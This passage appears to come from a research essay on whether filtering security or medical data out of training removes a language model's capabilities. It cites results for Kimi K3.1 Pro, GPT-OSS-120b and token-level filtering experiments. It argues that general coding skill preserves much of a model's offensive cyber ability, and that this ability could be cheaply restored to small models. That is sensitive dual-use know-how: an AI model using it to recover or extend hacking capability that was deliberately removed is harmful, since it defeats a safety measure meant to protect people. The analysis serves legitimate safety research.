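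Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gives two reasons why so much of the ability survived. First, Moonshot removed security data from two later stages of training, including reinforcement learning, but kept the general coding tasks. Someone who can read a large program, form a theory about it and test the theory has most of the skills needed to exploit a flaw. Second, K3.1 Pro started from K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks.

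The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government institutes found K3 far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks. It suggests that distillation may be the reason, since K3 could have learned general skills from outputs that contained little about hacking. That may be true of K3, but K3.1 Pro then improved from 33 to 81 per cent without the attack material. General training can evidently improve a very large model's cyber skills a great deal, as Anthropic has argued.

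Similarly, OpenAI roughly halved several biology-related datasets in GPT-OSS-120b's pretraining, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, in which even a tenfold cut in exposure only halved what a model stored.

### Would a very small model lose more?

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured how the effect of removing training data changes with model size. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters from scratch and removed medical text from the training data as a harmless stand-in for dangerous material. One method removed whole documents, and a more precise one removed only the medical tokens.

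They expressed the damage as a slowdown:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_{\text{filtered}}}{C_{\text{unfiltered}}}$$

Here $C_{\text{filtered}}$ is the computation used to train the filtered model, and $C_{\text{unfiltered}}$ is the computation an ordinary model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the 1.8B model, removing documents gave a slowdown of about 30, and removing tokens gave a slowdown of more than 7,000. Rathi and Radford increased the training data in step with model size, so computation grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. The token-filtered model therefore predicts medical text about as well as an ordinary model 80 times smaller.

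The slowdown was lower for smaller models. This makes sense because a small model learns less about a specialist subject, so it has less knowledge to lose. On this evidence, filtering would damage a 4B model's knowledge less than a frontier model's.

This result is limited to predicting medical text, because the smaller models did too badly on medical exam questions for Rathi and Radford to compare them that way. The direction of the result may also depend on the method. *DETER* (2026) studies suppression, which actively trains a model against a subject, and suggests that a larger model might have enough spare capacity to keep the knowledge anyway. *DETER* also tested medicine, and its largest model had about 1 billion parameters.

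For practical skills, I expect the opposite pattern, with small models losing more. K3.1 Pro lost about a tenth of its score when Moonshot removed the attack material, probably because its general coding ability made up for most of the loss. A 4B model has much less general ability to fall back on. Without its security training, alias3-micro is Qwen3.5 4B, whose score is 64 per cent lower. The comparison is rough, since the tests differ and alias3-micro's training also taught it to work as an agent. The Linux agent's results also support this expectation, because it failed only on the type of problem that its training left out.

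Removing attack data from a small model's training data might take away most of its hacking skill. But the Linux agent cost little to train, so restoring that skill for a narrow task could also be cheap.
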